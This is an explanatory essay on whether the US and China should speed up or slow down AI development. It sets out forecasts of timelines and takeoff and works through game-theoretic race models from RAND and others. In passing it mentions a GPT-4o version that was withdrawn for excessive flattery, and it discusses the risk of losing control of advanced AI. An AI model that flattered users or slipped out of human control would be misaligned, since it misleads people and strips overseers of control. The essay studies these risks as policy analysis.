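# Fast or slow: the pace of AI development in the competition between the United States and China

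## What slow and fast mean in the US-China AI competition

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Each fears that the other could turn a decisive lead into lasting military and economic power. Many people who build and study AI also fear that hurrying will cause accidents or make new weapons easier to obtain, and that both countries would suffer the consequences. The pace of AI development is therefore a question of foreign policy as well as engineering.

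The argument mostly concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar definition. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A few companies build the *frontier* models, the most capable at any given time.

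### A forecast, a process and a decision

People use "slow" and "fast" of three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The forecast is the *timeline*, or how long it will be before someone builds AGI or superintelligence. Informed people disagree widely about it. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years off. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government would have time to build new institutions on Kreps's timeline, but on Brundage's it would have to work with whatever safeguards it could put together in about a year.

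Slow and fast describe *takeoff*, the rise in AI capability once AI helps to build its own successors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff of that length is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though many people would call it fast. Takeoff differs from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities change the economy.

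Some of this feedback is already visible. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, a leading American lab. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include models from other labs. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

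The decision is *pace*, how fast a company or government chooses to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a model of AI development in which takeoff and pace appear as separate terms of one equation:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here F is a capability index that runs from 0 (AI that automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses top experts in every scientific domain). K is the lab's *compute*, the chips and computing time it uses to train and run models, and x is the share of that compute that goes to capability research. The exponent ε determines how much extra research compute helps. The takeoff feedback, φ(F), reflects how better models make research more productive, tenfold over the full range of F in the paper's calibration. The lab chooses x but not φ. With ε at one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace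 at a given level of capability, so a lab would have to cut its research compute by three quarters to halve its pace.

These values are assumed, not measured, but they show why the timing of a slowdown could matter as much as its length. At full speed, the lab in the model takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the index and about 3 months to cover the rest, so waiting three months near the end would hold back as much capability as waiting 15 months at the start.

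Timeline, takeoff and pace also affect one another. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Part of the reasoning was that chips accumulate during a long wait, so a late breakthrough could use a large stock of them at once. On this view, going fast early makes the later takeoff slower. This holds only if the stock of chips grows at much the same rate whatever happens in AI, which is doubtful because success in AI attracts money for more chips.

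### What speed buys and what delay buys

Moving faster may let a country gain advantages and deny them to its rival. Abraham and colleagues list what a country might gain by building AGI first: influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation, gave an example to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). In it, a leading company announces a model that can produce the equivalent of one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. Whichever government could use that workforce could attack or repair computer networks on a scale its rival could not match. Building AGI sooner would also bring earlier benefits in ordinary areas such as medicine and science.

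Delay may allow more time for safety research, for building defences against AI-assisted attacks, and for institutions to write and enforce rules. The compute model gives a rough estimate of how much compute delay could free for safety. At full speed, its lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Halving the pace would free 37.5% of the total. If all of that went to safety, safety's share would rise to 42.5% without reducing the compute for customers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much safety the extra compute would produce.

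Time pressure can also reduce safety work. Brundage notes that by 2025 companies typically allowed a few days to a few weeks for outside testing of a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to more mature safety procedures and part to competition. He also points to flaws that companies failed to fix before release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

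The usual reason for racing is the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this belief is true, a race also increases the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. A state that expects to lose everything by coming second has a strong motive to stop the leader by force.

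### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. What one state does to protect itself makes another less secure, the other responds in kind, and both are left worse off. International relations scholars call this the *security dilemma*. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978 and stressed that much depends on whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, because they tend to assume the worst when they cannot.

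Kreps's example is the early nuclear era. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union each built up forces it could regard as protection, while knowing little about the other's capabilities and intentions. Crises followed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, with several near misses.

AI makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's capabilities and intentions. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but much of the progress in AI is in datasets, private code and engineering methods. A model that finds software flaws will help its owner both to patch networks at home and to break into networks abroad, and outsiders cannot tell which use the owner intends. Rivals can roughly estimate each other's computing power, because large data centres take up land and use a great deal of electricity, and few companies can make the chips inside them. They can learn much less about what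 that computing power is used for.

### Who sets the pace

In the United States, companies make most of the decisions that set the pace of AI development from week to week. They divide compute between research, safety and customers, and they choose when to release a model. Investors decide how much the companies can spend on chips and data centres. Competition also affects working hours. Abraham and colleagues cite Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

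Washington influences the pace of AI development mostly indirectly, and at home the Trump administration has used that influence to speed it up. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation. His Genesis Mission, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data for AI for science. Another order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), supports sales of American AI abroad. Governments can also speed up or slow the construction of data centres and the power supply they need.

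The main US policy tool towards China, by contrast, is export controls, which are meant to slow AI development there. These rules restrict the sale or rental of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, to limit how much compute Chinese developers can get. They work because the supply chain depends on a few companies. As Brundage describes it, American designers such as Nvidia depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, and together these companies account for most advanced AI chips. But the controls can be evaded, and Brundage cites a 2025 newspaper report of Chinese companies that flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around them. He also expects China to make a larger share of the world's computing power itself over time.

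In China, too, companies build the leading models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The state sets national plans, steers public money into chips and data centres, owns most of the electricity grid, and requires developers to register public AI services with the authorities. Beijing can intervene in a company's affairs more directly than Washington usually does, but a shortage of advanced chips limits how fast either the government or the companies can go. Several Chinese developers also publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No government can recall these models after release, so their capabilities would remain available even if development later slowed by decision.

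The contest between states overlaps with a separate contest between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry, because they compete with each other for customers, staff and investment. Brundage points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow a company to relax its safeguards if others do so. A domestic rival can trigger that as easily as a Chinese one. This complicates a coordinated slowdown, because two governments could agree on restraint and then fail to impose it on their own companies, or American companies could agree among themselves while Chinese ones carried on. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but their model, which in its basic form is a prisoner's dilemma, assumes that countries guide what their companies do.

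### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their reports, websites and correspondence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order applies the new name to whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. That definition covers even a spam filter, so the new name can mislead readers of official US documents.

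Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Usage remains mixed. Giella found a State Department page that announces an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. A White House claim to lead in Super Intelligence is therefore a claim about AI in general. Technology executives signed an "SI accord" on the day of the order, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), but the name alone does not make it an agreement about AI that outperforms humans.

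### RAND and the main positions

Much of the most explicit analysis of the race comes from RAND, a nonprofit that has long advised the US government. RAND began its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Its guiding question, according to Mitre and Predd in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, was how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. Joel Predd now directs RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which houses this work. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page reports hundreds of "Day After" games, simulations in which officials, executives and academics rehearse their response to sudden advances in AI.

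RAND as a whole gets its funding largely from government. *How We're Funded* lists $469.7 million in revenue for fiscal 2025, including about $185 million from the Army, the Air Force, and the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies, and $2.9 million from private companies. The center instead funds its studies from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts. Its donors include Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy, which gave $6 million to the RAND center then responsible for the AGI work. In *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, Open Philanthropy lists that gift under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

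RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The funding is a reason to expect the center to treat AGI as a serious possibility. It is less useful for predicting which policy a RAND publication will favour, since RAND has published arguments for speed, for caution and for neither. The American perspective is a clearer limitation, because the guiding question is what the US government should do.

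Advocates of speed want the United States to reach AGI first because they think coming second to China would be worse than the risks of haste. Advocates of slowing down want more time for safety, either through restraint by one side alone or through coordinated deceleration, in which each rival slows only if the others do. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, states would deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND put resilience first so that the United States can survive the transition however quickly it comes. They do not seek to win the race or restrict its pace. Michael Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium combines resilience with restraint, good intelligence about the rival and continued investment. Chinese officials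 speak of pursuing development and security together, and object to American chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back.

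## RAND's model of the choice between speed and caution

Game theory can show when two rivals would hold back and when they would race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) with the first formal model of how competition to build superintelligence tempts developers to skimp on safety. Abraham and colleagues point out that this early model leaves out why countries invest in the race at all. In their own model, a country weighs the prize for coming first against the danger of hurrying.

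### Two countries and four numbers

In the basic version, two countries each choose between two strategies. *Baseline* development includes risk mitigation, and *accelerated* development gives up some of it for speed. The countries choose once, at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. Exactly one of them then builds AGI.

The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. B is also positive, because the country that comes second can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c when AGI arrives. c represents shared dangers such as loss of control over the AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

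Abraham and colleagues use only letters, but numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Two cautious countries can each expect 70, the average of 100 and 40. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 40, which comes to 82 before it pays c. Its cautious rival can expect 58 before c. Here are one country's expected payoffs for a small c and for a larger one:

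| What the two countries do | This country's expected payoff | If c = 5 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 77 | 62 |
| Only the rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 50 |

If the rival is cautious, acceleration raises a country's expected payoff from 70 to 82, a gain of 12, but it also brings on the cost c. If the rival is already accelerating, acceleration raises the payoff from 58 to 70 before c. That is again a gain of 12, and this time it adds no cost, because both countries will pay c anyway. Call this gain g:

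$$g = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

The expected benefit of speed is the improvement in a country's chance of coming first multiplied by the first-mover advantage, which is what the country gains by coming first instead of second. In the example, this benefit is 0.2 × 60, or 12.

When c is 5, g is larger than c, and each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If the other holds back, accelerating yields 77 instead of 70, and if the other accelerates, it yields 65 instead of 53. So both accelerate and end up with 65, although both would have had 70 if they had held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

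When c is 20, a country whose rival is cautious gets 70 by staying cautious and 62 by accelerating, so it has no reason to accelerate. If its rival accelerates, it does better to accelerate too, since it gets 50 instead of 38. Mutual caution and mutual speed are therefore both *Nash equilibria*, outcomes from which neither country can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual caution, but they have to coordinate to reach it.

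The dividing line depends on A − B rather than on A alone, so the promise of enormous benefits from AGI does not create a race by itself. If B rose from 40 to 80 because the country that came second could adopt the technology quickly, g would fall to 4, and even a cost of 5 would be enough for a coordination game. Acceleration can at most turn an even chance into a certain win, so g can never exceed half of A − B, which is 30 in the original example. If the shared cost of haste is above 30, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, however much speed improves the odds.

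The variable c measures only the *additional* danger that comes from hurrying, not the total danger of AGI. Suppose AGI also carried a risk worth 50 to each country even if both took the baseline path. Every payoff in the table would drop by 50, and every comparison would stay the same. So a person who thinks AGI is terribly dangerous at any speed would set c low, and in this model would have little reason to hold back, because somebody always builds AGI in the end.

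The argument changes if the two countries can choose not to build. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, models that choice for superintelligence. If both sides pause, nothing happens. If they race, one side wins, and there is some probability that the winner loses control, with disastrous results for both. Write W for the value of winning and D for the size of the loss in a disaster. The prisoner's dilemma ends once the probability of disaster exceeds

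$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who held that mutual restraint could work only if the odds of catastrophe were "well north of 50%". That is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is no worse than a victory is good. One commenter noted that some decision-makers might come close to this view, because superintelligence built soon could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

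### How sure a country must be of its rival

A coordination game still leaves a country to guess what its rival will do. The payoffs above imply a simple rule for how confident it must be, although Abraham and colleagues do not state it. Let q be the probability that the rival is cautious. Acceleration gains g − c against a cautious rival and g against a fast one, so its average gain is

$$q(g - c) + (1 - q)g = g - qc$$

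This is negative only when q is greater than g/c. If g is 12 and c is 20, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Two governments could therefore fully agree about the danger and still race, because each thought the other was only 50% likely to hold back.

| Shared cost of haste (c) | Confidence a country needs before caution pays (g/c, with g = 12) |
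|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4, which is impossible |
| 13 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.20 |

For a country just above the threshold, with c at 13, caution is the better choice only if it is almost certain that its rival will also be cautious. In practice, this is close to a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 60, caution is the better choice even if the rival will probably race.

This ratio also shows what inspections could achieve. Abraham and colleagues recommend that the two countries share information and verify each other's commitments. In a coordination game, this addresses the problem directly by raising q. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would achieve nothing, because a country that learned for certain that its rival was being cautious would accelerate and collect 77 instead of 70.

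*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion than RAND. In Tan's model, players decide when to deploy AGI, the loser gets approximately nothing, and a failed deployment ruins everyone. Both players bear the ruin no matter who causes it, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a loss. The region grows as the potential catastrophe grows.

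Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other is accelerating. In RAND's terms, Tan's players treat q as zero, so the gain from speed is g whatever the value of c. The arithmetic is therefore the same in both models, and the disagreement is about whether a country in the middle of a race could still believe that its rival might stop.

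Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they would not change the prize for winning. That follows if q stays at zero, but a visible accident might change what each government expects of the other, as well as its estimate of the danger. One of Tan's remedies is to reduce the prize by making the winner share its gains. B would then rise and g would fall, which would help even if the governments did not trust each other at all.

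### Interim returns and timelines

Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. In an ordinary repeated game, if two players know how many rounds they will play, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, because there is no later round in which to retaliate. The same reasoning then rules out cooperation in each earlier round. If they do not know when the game will end and care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation can keep both cooperating. But AGI arrives only once, and in the model its arrival ends the game.

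In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. The countries then collect interim returns from the AI they have so far: C each if both are cautious, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Suppose first that each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives. On average it will collect interim returns p/(1 − p) times. Neither country gains by leaving the cautious path as long as

$$(1 - p)(g - c) < p(C - F)$$

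The left side is how much accelerating raises a country's expected payoff from AGI, weighted by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. The right side is how much accelerating reduces its interim returns, weighted by the chance that AGI does not arrive in that round.

Abraham and colleagues list a high p, meaning a long expected wait for AGI, among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but it favours caution only if caution earns more than acceleration during the wait. With c = 5, the contest for AGI itself favours speed. If caution earns 2 more per round than acceleration, the condition becomes 7(1 − p) < 2p, and caution is the better choice only if p is above about 0.78. If a round lasts a year, that means an average wait of more than four and a half years. A long wait helps here because the rewards of caution have time to add up.

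With c = 20, the contest for AGI favours caution. But if acceleration also earns 2 more per round, the condition becomes 8(1 − p) > 2p, and caution requires p *below* 0.8, or an average wait of less than five years. This time a long wait works against caution, because the shared catastrophe is far away while the extra revenue or military capability from moving fast arrives every year.

Each forecast in the previous section would therefore lead to opposite advice in the two examples. Kreps's forecast of 15 to 30 years corresponds to a p between 0.93 and 0.97, which supports caution in the first example and undermines it in the second. An average wait of two years, closer to Brundage's view, gives a p of 0.5 and reverses both results. The timeline makes no difference when the interim returns and the contest for AGI favour the same strategy.

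Abraham and colleagues leave open whether C or F is larger. Faster development might bring better products to market and give the armed forces better tools, but it might also cause accidents that drive customers away. A government has to determine which is larger before it can know whether a longer timeline would help cooperation.

Although the model is about pace, acceleration in it does not bring AGI any sooner. The probability p is the same whatever the countries do, and speed affects only who wins and how dangerous the result is. The model therefore leaves out the benefits of having AGI earlier and the value of the extra years that delay would give governments to prepare.

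### Punishment needs detection

The model so far assumes that each country sticks to its strategy. If countries can respond to each other, caution becomes possible in more cases. Abraham and colleagues examine a *grim trigger* strategy, under which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

Write D for the interim return to each country when both accelerate. With the terms rearranged, RAND's condition for mutual caution is

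$$(1 - p)g + p(F - D) < c + \frac{p}{1 - p}(C - D)$$

The left side is the gain from defecting, and the right side is the lasting loss that follows. If the interim returns are all equal, the condition becomes (1 − p)g < c. A defector has a head start for only one round, so it gains g only if AGI arrives in that round, but it loses c for certain because both countries will be rushing by the time AGI arrives. With g at 12 and c at 5, the one-off game was a prisoner's dilemma, but under the grim trigger caution holds whenever p is above about 0.58.

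All of this assumes that the other country notices a defection at once. If it takes k rounds to notice, the defector benefits from AGI arriving in any of those rounds, and the temptation grows to (1 − pᵏ)g. With p at 0.8, the temptation is 2.4 for a delay of one round, 4.3 for two and 5.9 for three. Since c is 5, caution holds with a delay of two rounds but not three. An agreement that would work with quick detection therefore fails with slow detection, even though the danger and the prize are the same. This is why Abraham and colleagues say that verification matters even more in repeated games than in one-off ones.

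*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more realistic model of pace. It models two firms and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction v of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

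What happens depends on how high that threat is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are two cutoffs:

$$(1 - v)(\alpha - \beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1 - v)\alpha$$

With α at 2, β at 1 and v at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, neither firm will permanently keep to the pace of safety research, because each would do better to race. If the rate is between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in RAND's coordination game. In one of the paper's examples in this range, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, and 0.3448 if it raced from the start, so it races.

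In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the disaster rate is above 1, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. RAND's basic model has no such case, since a country that faces a fast rival always does better to accelerate. One fast country is enough to impose the whole of c, so the other gains no safety by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the leader's capability, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until its rival catches up. If disaster is likely enough, this temporary safety outweighs the ground the leader loses.

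Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival responds, so in the middle range restraint survives only if the delay between internal progress and deployment is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, restraint fails even with no delay, and above the upper cutoff it survives any delay. Detection therefore matters most when people judge the danger to be serious but not overwhelming.

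Better detection can also do harm, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but cannot start again, and that do not know whether their rival is rational or a fanatic who will never stop. If they have little trust in the rival's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or may race on to disaster. In that range, somewhat faster detection can do harm because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still.

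### Limits that RAND acknowledges

Abraham and colleagues list about a dozen assumptions that other researchers could change. Several of them would alter the results a good deal.

One assumption of the model is that coming first is better. A country that comes second might copy the leader's work at lower cost and learn from its mistakes. If B were larger than A, g would be negative, and both countries would do better to hold back whatever the other did. The United States and China may also be competing for different things. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that American developers may be more focused on building frontier models, and Chinese developers on spreading AI through the economy. The model combines the payoffs from both activities in A and B.

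Another assumption is that the two countries face identical payoffs and see them in the same way. If one government puts c at 20 and the other puts it at 5, the less worried government will accelerate whatever its rival does. The more worried one, if it knows this, will accelerate too, because it would get 50 by accelerating and only 38 by being cautious. In the one-off game, one sceptical government is therefore enough to produce a race, so convincing only Washington or only Beijing of the danger would not prevent one.

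In RAND's model, one fast country also creates as much danger as two. If c were instead 5 when one country accelerates and 20 when both do, accelerating would still yield more than holding back against a cautious rival (77 instead of 70), but less against a fast one (50 instead of 53). Each country would want to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of *chicken*, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI under their original assumptions, but this small change produces it. A country would then have a reason to commit publicly to speed, hoping that its rival would give way.

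The model also has only two players, while the real contest includes several competing labs in each country. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though each expects to end up worse off.

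### A leader and a follower

Roussel and colleagues relax the assumption that the rivals are equal. In their model, two countries choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely.

Apart from the difference in capability, Roussel and colleagues mainly change who creates the danger. In RAND's model, one fast country endangers everyone, whoever wins, while in theirs the danger depends only on the winner's conduct. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If a pausing country wins, there is none. A country that pauses while its rival races can therefore still prevent a catastrophe if it wins.

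They measure everything against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Let K be the cost of losing control of superintelligence and W the advantage of winning over losing, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. Let s be the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which is 0.85, and let σ measure how unpredictable the contest is. Finally, let r be the rival's chance of winning if both pause. A country will pause in response to a pause if

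$$K \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)r - 1$$

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

$$K \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma} - 1\right)r - 1$$

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, which are the values for one of the cases the authors plot, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Country | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | K above 1.6 | K above 8.9 |
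| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | K above 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance of winning | K above 3.6 | K above 16.4 |

Suppose both countries think losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good, so K is 2. If they are equally matched, they are in a coordination game and could pause together if they trusted each other. If one has a large lead, it will pause whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The follower will then race, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *subversion*.

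If K is 5, the lead has the opposite effect. Equal rivals still pause only if they trust each other, but a leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower will then pause too. A large American lead could therefore make a joint slowdown harder or easier, depending on how bad both governments think a loss of control would be.

A smaller prize also makes rivals more willing to pause. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold at which equal rivals will pause together drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one side always wins, and a larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict and a burst of speed less decisive. They have therefore shown that countries are more willing to pause when the outcome of a race is hard to foresee, but not that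 doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence would have the same effect.

In the model, a "pause" is closer to perfectly safe development than to a moratorium, because even when both countries pause, one of them still wins, without any risk. Pausing would be less attractive in reality than in the model, since a moratorium would delay the benefits as well as the danger, and careful development would still carry some risk.

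### When rivals can also sabotage each other

In all of these models, countries can only choose how fast to develop AI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Root (2026) lets the United States and China interfere with each other as well. Root also begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other.

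Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can sustain caution. But their grim trigger works only if a country that has been cheated can still respond, so it would be a weak deterrent against a rival that expected a new weapon or a first strike to prevent any response.

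In the last version of Root's model, the dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate over time. These dangers could create the conditions for cooperation, by which Root means working together to stop AGI from spreading to others. Two countries could do that without slowing their own development.

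## The case for moving as fast as possible

Most people who want the United States to move as fast as possible do not use formal models, but their claims correspond to quantities in RAND's. They believe that the first-mover advantage is very large and that China would not hold back even if it promised to. Many also believe that haste adds little danger. In RAND's model, a country that accepted all of this would accelerate. Advocates of speed also argue that delay postpones the benefits of AI, a drawback the model leaves out.

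The main official statement of the case is *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which the Trump administration describes a race for "global dominance" that America must win as it won the space race. The law firm Katten, in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, counts over 90 federal actions in the plan, which aims to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres and power supplies, and sell American AI to allies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has a leading role in AI policy, went further in September 2026, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

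Outside government, the technology analyst Ben Thompson opposes a slowdown for different reasons. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to plan around a catastrophe, and he trusts people to solve problems as they arise. He also thinks a slowdown would serve the leading labs' commercial interests.

### Does a lead bring lasting power?

The White House expects whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" to set global standards and to gain economically and militarily. Building the largest ecosystem is a broader aim than building AGI first, because it includes chips, applications and foreign customers as well as models. Bessent's talk of a rival that pulls away implies a lead that grows until nobody can close it, which is a stronger claim. AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a lead.

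This step assumes that better models quickly make a country more powerful, and that the country behind cannot copy them first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must lead in to count as ahead, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination, since a country's strength also depends on manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances. An advocate of speed can reply that AGI would improve most of these things, because it would do the work of engineers and planners. But factories and power stations would still take time to build, and the White House itself warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid.

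Copying is a harder problem for the argument. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms *distil* closed American models by training their own models on the outputs. Bessent's answer was for America to develop more open models. These might win users away from Chinese ones, but they would also be easier to copy. If copying shrinks the American lead, the United States must keep advancing to stay ahead, which seems like a reason for speed. But American progress then also speeds up China's, and an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too.

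### Would China keep a promise to slow down?

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium on AI development. Qi (2026) reports the remark in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The argument assumes that China would continue development, openly or in secret. In RAND's model, moderate doubt about the rival can be enough to make speed the better choice, so the argument does not require certainty that China would continue.

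A pause need not depend on a promise. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that ends if the others do not follow. A government could try the same thing and would lose only the time it spent waiting. But a rival could pretend to follow, and the pause would then last as long as the deception did.

Some opponents of a slowdown object to enforcement itself. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Max Hodak as saying, on a November 2026 panel, that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". How intrusive enforcement would be depends on what the ban covers. Inspectors could watch the few very large data centres that train frontier models without watching everyone's computers. Hodak's objection would be much stronger if better methods later allowed a small data centre to train a dangerous model.

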